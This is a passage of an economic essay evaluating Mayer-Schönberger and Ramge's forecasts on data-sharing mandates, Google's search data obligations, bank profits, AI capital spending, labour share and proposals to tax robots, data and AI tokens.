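- Large companies may use each other's data too.

In this hypothetical example, a company with 40% of a market must share 20% of its data, and one with 30% must share 15%. Each company's share of the data equals its market share, and no records overlap. The table gives the results as percentages of all the data in the market.

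| Company | Own data | Received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40 | 4.5 | 44.5 |
| Second | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Small rival | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |

The leader's advantage over the small rival falls from 8 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. But these sharing rates are higher than the "up to 3 to 5 percent" that Mayer-Schönberger gave MIT Technology Review as a rough calculation. If the leader shares 5% and the second company 3%, the leader's advantage is still about 5 to 1.

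The effect on the product depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. In many simple statistical estimates, the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. By that rule, the leader's error starts at 35% of the small rival's. It rises to 44% at Mayer-Schönberger's rates and to 63% at the generous ones.

The authors hope that rivals will use the data to build independent assistants, so that someone could shop on Amazon with advice from another company. They also expect random samples to protect against shared mistakes, because each assistant would learn from different records. This seems too optimistic, since random samples from one data set differ only by chance. If Amazon's records are biased, every large sample will have the same bias. Different algorithms and data from several companies would do more to prevent shared mistakes.

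### Objections to sharing

The 2018 article's proposal would require companies to attach descriptions of what the data is and where it came from, which partly answers Li's complaint about interoperability. But descriptions don't make two companies' categories match, so people would still have to agree on common ones.

Li compared the scheme to data portability, the European right to move one's personal data from one company to another. Mayer-Schönberger answers that portability helps competition only if millions of people use it, and each of them has little reason to. They must also trust every new company with data that still identifies them. His mandate avoids both problems because companies share data directly, without customers having to act.

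But removing names does not make detailed records anonymous. Biancotti and Ciocca (2019), in *Opening Internet Monopolies to Competition with Data Sharing Mandates*, support the idea as a way to solve the "cold start problem", in which a new company has no data because it has no users. They warn that no method at the time could guarantee anonymity for very detailed data, so regulators must weigh the data's usefulness against the risk of exposing people. Mayer-Schönberger was more hopeful about new cryptographic methods.

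In a review of *Access Rules*, a later book by Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge, Timcke (2025) objects that the pair say little about how to stop big technology companies from capturing the regulator, though they acknowledge that these companies lobby heavily and exchange staff with government. The objection has force because so much depends on details such as what counts as anonymous and who defines the market.

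### From a German proposal to orders against Google

Germany's Social Democratic Party took up the idea in 2018, when it commissioned a "Data for All" proposal from Mayer-Schönberger and the economist Justus Haucap, and it adopted the policy at its 2019 conference, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Unlocking innovation through data access*. The institute also credits Mayer-Schönberger with directly influencing Germany's 2021 data strategy. It sees his ideas in a later change to German competition law that lets authorities compel access to data in some cases, and says his work contributed to the EU's Digital Markets Act. The institute is his employer, and its account does not separate his influence from that of others who wanted similar laws.

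Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires search engines run by very large platforms, which the Act calls gatekeepers, to offer rivals anonymised data on queries, rankings, clicks and views on fair terms. Google began selling such a data set in March 2024, and *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains why almost nobody bought it. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed more than 90% of unique queries. The remaining data was on average four and a half months old when delivered.

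On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google in detail how to comply. Rijo reports that Google must give rivals daily records for up to five years, with more precise locations, at a price that reflects Google's costs rather than Google's estimate of the data's value. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* confirms that AI chatbots with a search function qualify for the data. Google may check whether a recipient poses a security or privacy risk, according to SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA*. The decision found no breach and imposed no fine.

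This is the closest any government has come to applying the book's proposal to search, but the differences are large. Only the gatekeeper shares data, the amount does not rise with its market share, and rivals have to pay for it. It is too early to know whether the data will help rivals win users.

In the United States, a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and ordered it to share data with competitors, among other remedies. Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, so the outcome was still open at the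 start of that month. The American remedy also requires proof of illegal conduct, whereas the book's mandate would apply to any company above the threshold. The fight over payments suggests that data isn't Google's only advantage, because a rival with equally good results would still struggle if Google paid to be the default search engine on phones.

### Concentration and new rivals since 2018

Google handled about nine in ten internet searches in 2018 and still did in late 2025. In the same IMF article, Mayer-Schönberger adds that six companies account for almost half the world's internet traffic, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon dominate AI computing capacity. Traffic is a poor measure of power, since one of the six is Netflix and films use a lot of data. Still, the figures fit the forecast of a few giants much better than the forecast of a general decline. They do not show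 that feedback data is the cause, because scale, network effects and payments to phone makers would produce the same pattern.

Research on the value of extra data only partly supports the feedback effect. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2019 study by Bajari and colleagues as evidence that more data improves prediction with diminishing returns. The study examined Amazon's own sales forecasts and found that a longer sales history improved a product's forecast by less and less, and that data on more products hardly helped. Hadfield and Koh suspect that AI agents that learn from their own work will keep improving for longer.

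Diminishing returns complicate the case for the mandate, though Mayer-Schönberger relies on them when he says that small companies would gain most from sharing. If returns fall quickly, a rival needs only a modest amount of data to compete, and the leader's data is less of a barrier than he fears. If they fall slowly, a rival given 3% to 5% of that data remains far behind. Search probably includes both cases. A small search engine can learn what people want from a common query, but even Google has few examples of rare queries, which is why its 30-user rule did so much damage.

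The rise of new AI companies is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the theory. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a search engine, shop or social network to supply feedback data, and trained their early models largely on text other people had written. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Goldfarb notes. Mayer-Schönberger had written that "Without data, even the best AI company will falter". The new companies did need enormous amounts of data, but not the giants' private user records, which were the subject of his argument about entry.

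Timcke asks whether computing power has become the real barrier, so that access to data would no longer be enough. In a 2025 article, Mayer-Schönberger argues that AI is "turbocharging" the feedback effect because the big platforms have both the data and the computers. He may yet be right about the next round of competition, since the new companies now have huge numbers of users to learn from and a later newcomer will not. Google's records also remain valuable. Google tried to keep AI chatbots out of the European scheme, and it would have had little reason to do so if the data were of no use to them.

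## What did the authors expect for banks, jobs and taxes, and what has happened?

Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge expected the owners of money, and the banks that manage it for them, to lose most from data-rich markets. Part of their reasoning was that banks judge borrowers on limited information. A bank lending to a café looks at its account balance, its repayment record and the property the bank could seize, because these are easy to check. In their theory, these measures stand in for richer facts, much as a hotel room's price stands in for details about the room. A newcomer that could see the café's daily sales and its suppliers' records might judge the loan better, and it would have no branches or ageing computers to pay for. Reading the Markets quotes their view that people will still need financial advice, but that "it will likely come from a machine".

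The rest of the reasoning concerns supply and demand. Suppose ten companies each want $10 million for projects that would earn 10%, 9%, 8% and so on down to 1%. Savers have $50 million. They fund the best five projects, and the going return is about 6%, the most that the fifth project can pay. Now suppose every second company, starting with the one that would earn 9%, no longer needs outside money. The savers still have $50 million, so they fund all five remaining projects, and the going return drops to about 2%. The authors expected something like this across the whole economy.

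They also expected "thousands of billions of dollars in individual holdings" to evaporate. That does not follow from lower returns alone. An investment that pays the same sum every year for ever has a simple value:

*price = yearly payment ÷ going return*

A bond that pays $6 a year forever is worth $100 when the going return is 6% and $300 when it is 2%. Falling returns therefore make existing owners richer, while new savers lose out. An owner loses only if the payment falls by a larger proportion than the return. If the payment fell to $1 as the return fell to 2%, the bond would be worth $50. Weak demand for capital would therefore not cause a crash in share prices by itself, because established companies' profits would also have to collapse.

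### Banks bought the technology

Morozov replied in New Left Review that the newcomers, fintech companies, were an ordinary case of capitalist competition. Firms with cheaper technology have always challenged older firms, which respond by copying or buying them. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, bought the payments company WePay in 2017. Its technology budget reached $11 billion in 2019, and Bank of America's was $10 billion. Investors put about $112 billion into fintech in 2018, by one estimate, and Morozov thought they wanted the profits of a traditional bank without its costs.

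He acknowledged that banks spent most of their technology money on keeping old systems running. Even this favoured bigger banks, since they can spread the cost more widely. Citigroup's chief executive gave this as the main reason for the $66 billion merger of two regional banks, SunTrust and BB&T. The authors had expected some of this. According to Li, their chapter on capital describes financial firms adopting new tools and merging with start-ups. They disagreed with Morozov mainly about whether the banks would still earn the profits afterwards.

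JPMorgan's profit rose 75%, from $32.5 billion in 2018 (Morozov) to $57 billion in 2025 (The Asian Banker, *JPMorgan Chase posts $57B profit in 2025, plans $105B spend*), while American consumer prices rose by less than 30%. Favourable interest rates helped, so the bank's use of data doesn't explain the whole increase. Its standout division manages other people's wealth, which is close to the work the authors expected machines to take over. The bank's technology budget is now close to $20 billion a year, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase CEO Dimon*. In the third quarter of 2026 the bank made $15.3 billion, up from $14.4 billion a year earlier, though Sweet (2026), in *Big banks post strong Q3 profits, but warn higher rates and inflation*, notes that analysts had expected more.

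JPMorgan is an unusually favorable example because few banks can spend on that scale, and even its managers are worried. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that technology competitors had "badly beat" the bank in the past. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears* reports that he was defending a plan to raise spending by $9 billion that year. In his April letter to shareholders, Dimon (2026) listed a growing set of fintech rivals in payments, digital banking and investing. An index of bank shares fell by more than 8% in the three months to mid-October, and Xinhua's *U.S. banks post mixed Q3 results* (2026) gives fear of AI as one reason, along with interest rates and geopolitics. Investors may be right to worry, but the large banks' profits do not yet show any damage.

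### The demand for capital

The forecast that companies would need less capital has gone badly wrong. In his later chapter on the feedback effect, Mayer-Schönberger argued that start-ups could manage with so little because, unlike Henry Ford, they have no factories to build, and they do not "even need huge server farms" because they can rent computers from somebody else. Twitter rented computers until 2010, and Uber relied on smartphones that its drivers and passengers already owned.

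American spending on data centres and their equipment is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. That is already a larger share of the economy than in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. By his count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made over $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they had spent in 2020. He expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the companies' cash from operations for the first time. They are therefore turning to outside investors, including banks and private lenders.

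The AI company Anthropic, founded in 2021, shows where Mayer-Schönberger's argument failed. It has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within a year, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). A young company can indeed rent its computers, but then whoever builds them needs the capital that it saved, and it still needs a lot of its own. In November 2026 investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The company's part of the proceeds, about $79 billion, would cover little more than a year of those commitments. Until 2026 the largest offering was that of the oil company Saudi Aramco, which raised $25.6 billion in 2019, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

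In the example of the ten companies, this is like a newcomer wanting $40 million for a project that would earn 12%. The savers would fund it and have money left for only the 10% project, so the going return would rise to 10%.

Investors have done well so far. Furman calculates that seven companies tied to the AI buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, while the rest of the American stock market has risen by about half. Yields on long-term government bonds also reached their highest levels in years in 2026, although Sweet links this to worries about public spending and inflation.

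One of Furman's figures gives the authors some support. Private investment, excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. This may be because ordinary companies need less capital than they used to. But higher interest rates also discourage building, and in the model Furman uses, the AI boom pushes rates up. Competition for capital may therefore be reducing investment in factories and offices, which is the reverse of what the authors predicted.

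A crash in AI shares would not make the forecast right either. Anthropic makes a loss under standard accounting rules, and many investors fear a bubble. If it burst, people could lose the trillions of dollars the authors warned about, but they would lose them because companies had raised too much money, whereas the authors expected companies to want too little.

None of these figures tests the claim about information. A company pays money for its chips however it chose the supplier, so a large bill doesn't show whether price mattered less in the choice. Anthropic's first day of trading shows only that price still matters a lot in financial markets. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, cutting the company's value by roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars, although investors had the same published accounts all day. A proper test would compare lenders who have rich data about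 their borrowers with lenders who don't, and measure how much weight each gives to the borrower's balance sheet.

### The labour share and unbundled work

The authors expected data-driven automation to put more people out of work. In the Hachette edition they write that this could further lower the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, "while it enriches investors and banks". This seems to conflict with the same book's prediction that investors and banks will lose out. Both could be true if the gains go to the owners of a few data companies while other investors lose, or if the gains come first and the losses later.

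The labour share can fall without any company cutting wages. Suppose one firm pays 70% of its income to its workers and a highly automated firm pays 40%. If the two have equal incomes, their combined labour share is 55%. If the automated firm grows until it earns 80% of the total, the combined share drops to 46%, though each firm still pays its workers the same share of its own income. The economist David Autor and his colleagues explain part of the real decline this way, and Mayer-Schönberger cites their work on such "superstar firms".

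In the American business sector outside farming, the labour share was above 60% for most of the second half of the 20th century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. The share moved in the direction the authors expected, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the main cause.

The authors proposed responding to automation by "unbundling" work. A job combines tasks, an income, and often a sense of purpose and some company. If software takes over a warehouse clerk's stock orders, she loses some tasks, but under present arrangements she may lose the rest too. The authors wanted people to think about these parts separately and to give money less weight in employment. Li reports that they discuss retraining, which helps people take up new tasks, and a universal basic income, which would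 pay everyone a regular sum whether or not they work.

A basic income could let people choose satisfying work over better-paid work, as the authors hoped. Someone who needs $2,800 a month can't afford to leave a dull job that pays $3,000 for a satisfying one that pays $2,200. With $1,000 a month from the state, she can. But paying that sum to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, well over half of what the federal government collects, although taxes on the better-off would recover some of it. Retraining is much cheaper, but it works only if software remains unable to do the new tasks for long enough to justify the effort.

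### What AI has done to employment so far

As of mid-2026, four economists at the Federal Reserve judge that AI's effects on the labour market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed" (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Companies are adopting AI quickly, but most still use it lightly or not at all. Its effect on productivity across the economy also looks small.

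Studies of particular workers help to explain the word "mixed". In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They compared occupations that AI can affect a great deal, such as software development and customer service, with occupations it can hardly affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after they adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm at once. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall in a similar way. This is the best evidence of harm, but technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring spree at the time, and the adjustment for firm-wide changes may not fully remove the effect of that.

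In a study also published in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records, which let them rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. The two results are compatible, since a company can stop hiring juniors without cutting the pay or hours of its existing staff. Both studies rely mostly on data from before AI agents could do a day's work unsupervised, so they are a poor guide to the next few years.

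Furman estimates that the AI boom has lowered the American unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, through spending by those building data centres and by people who feel richer because share prices have risen.

### Taxing robots and rewarding employers

If machines replace workers, the state loses the taxes those workers paid. Leonhardt describes the authors' answer as a "robo tax" that would partly replace the payroll tax, shifting some of the tax from human employment to machines. American employers and employees each pay 7.65% in payroll tax on most wages, mainly for pensions and health care in old age.

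Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and costs her employer $53,825 with payroll tax, while a machine that does the same work costs $52,000 a year. The employer picks the machine, though it costs more than the clerk's wage, because the payroll tax applies only to her. If the government halves the employer's payroll tax and charges $1,000 a year on the machine, the clerk costs about $51,900 and the machine $53,000, so she keeps her job. The argument for moving tax from wages to machines is good to the extent that the present system favours machines.

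Defining a robot is much harder. An official can count welding arms, but spreadsheets also replace clerks, and an update can suddenly double the work a program does. Taxing every machine that saves labour would also discourage the use of machines that make workers more productive and better paid.

The authors also proposed a tax credit for employment, which Li sees as a way to link their tax proposals to their retraining plans. With a credit, the government only has to count workers and doesn't need to define a robot. But it wastes money on jobs that were never in danger. If a company with 100 staff gets $2,000 for each of them, and would otherwise have dismissed five, the state pays $200,000 to save five jobs, or $40,000 each.

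### Paying tax in data

The most original proposal was to let companies pay part of their tax in data. In the Hachette edition, the authors suggest that carmakers could give the government anonymised sensor records, which would show where roads are dangerous. If many cars brake suddenly on one bend, for instance, the records could reveal the danger before anyone dies there. The authors also propose using data from farms and supermarkets to improve food safety, and data from online courses to improve schools.

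If a carmaker owed €100 million in tax and offered braking records in place of €20 million of it, the government would first have to decide whether the records were worth that much. They have no obvious market price, and their value depends on what the government already knows. A tax paid in data therefore requires a price for data, even though the authors want people to rely less on prices.

Some governments do accept tax in kind. Britain lets heirs settle inheritance tax with important works of art, appraised by experts. The heirs lose the art, but the carmaker keeps a copy of the records it hands over and so gives up almost nothing.

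The treasury would have €20 million less to spend on things like pensions. The exchange makes sense only if the braking data save the government at least that much, for example through fewer crashes and hospital bills. Even then, a law requiring the data would be cheaper.

European governments have mostly taken that cheaper route. Several carmakers exchange safety warnings from their vehicles with road authorities through a partnership called Data for Road Safety, and get no tax reduction for it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets public bodies demand data from companies in exceptional circumstances. Medium-sized and large companies must provide it free in an emergency, but in other cases they can usually ask the state for fair compensation. Both arrangements put private data to public use, as the authors wanted, but neither is a tax.

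### The taxes under debate in 2026

American politicians now have plenty of other proposals. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation. It includes the robot tax, as well as equal tax treatment of labour and capital, which has much the same purpose as the authors' swap. Its data taxes would charge companies such as platforms and data brokers for the data they deal in, but do not treat data as a means of payment.

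Several members of Congress prefer to tax AI's output. In August 2026 Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, which he presented as protection against mass unemployment in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It would tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and companies use for billing. The money would pay for building homes and infrastructure and for the care of children and old people, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Tokens are far easier to count than robots, but two texts of very different value may use the same number of them. Other Democrats would tax the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly wants to use technology taxes to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers,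 according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan comes closest to a tax in kind. According to the Taiwanese news digest *抗衡AI取代人力 美國政界學界倡議徵稅方案* (方, 2026), companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a special tax in their own shares. A public fund could end up owning as much as half of each company. Unlike data, shares could fund pensions, because the public fund could sell them or collect dividends. But the public would lose money if the AI companies lost value.

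The same digest reports a simpler suggestion from Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. They argue that stronger taxes on income from capital may work better than a special tax on AI, because most of AI's gains will probably take the form of capital income. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge had less reason to rely on such taxes, because they expected the returns on capital to shrink.
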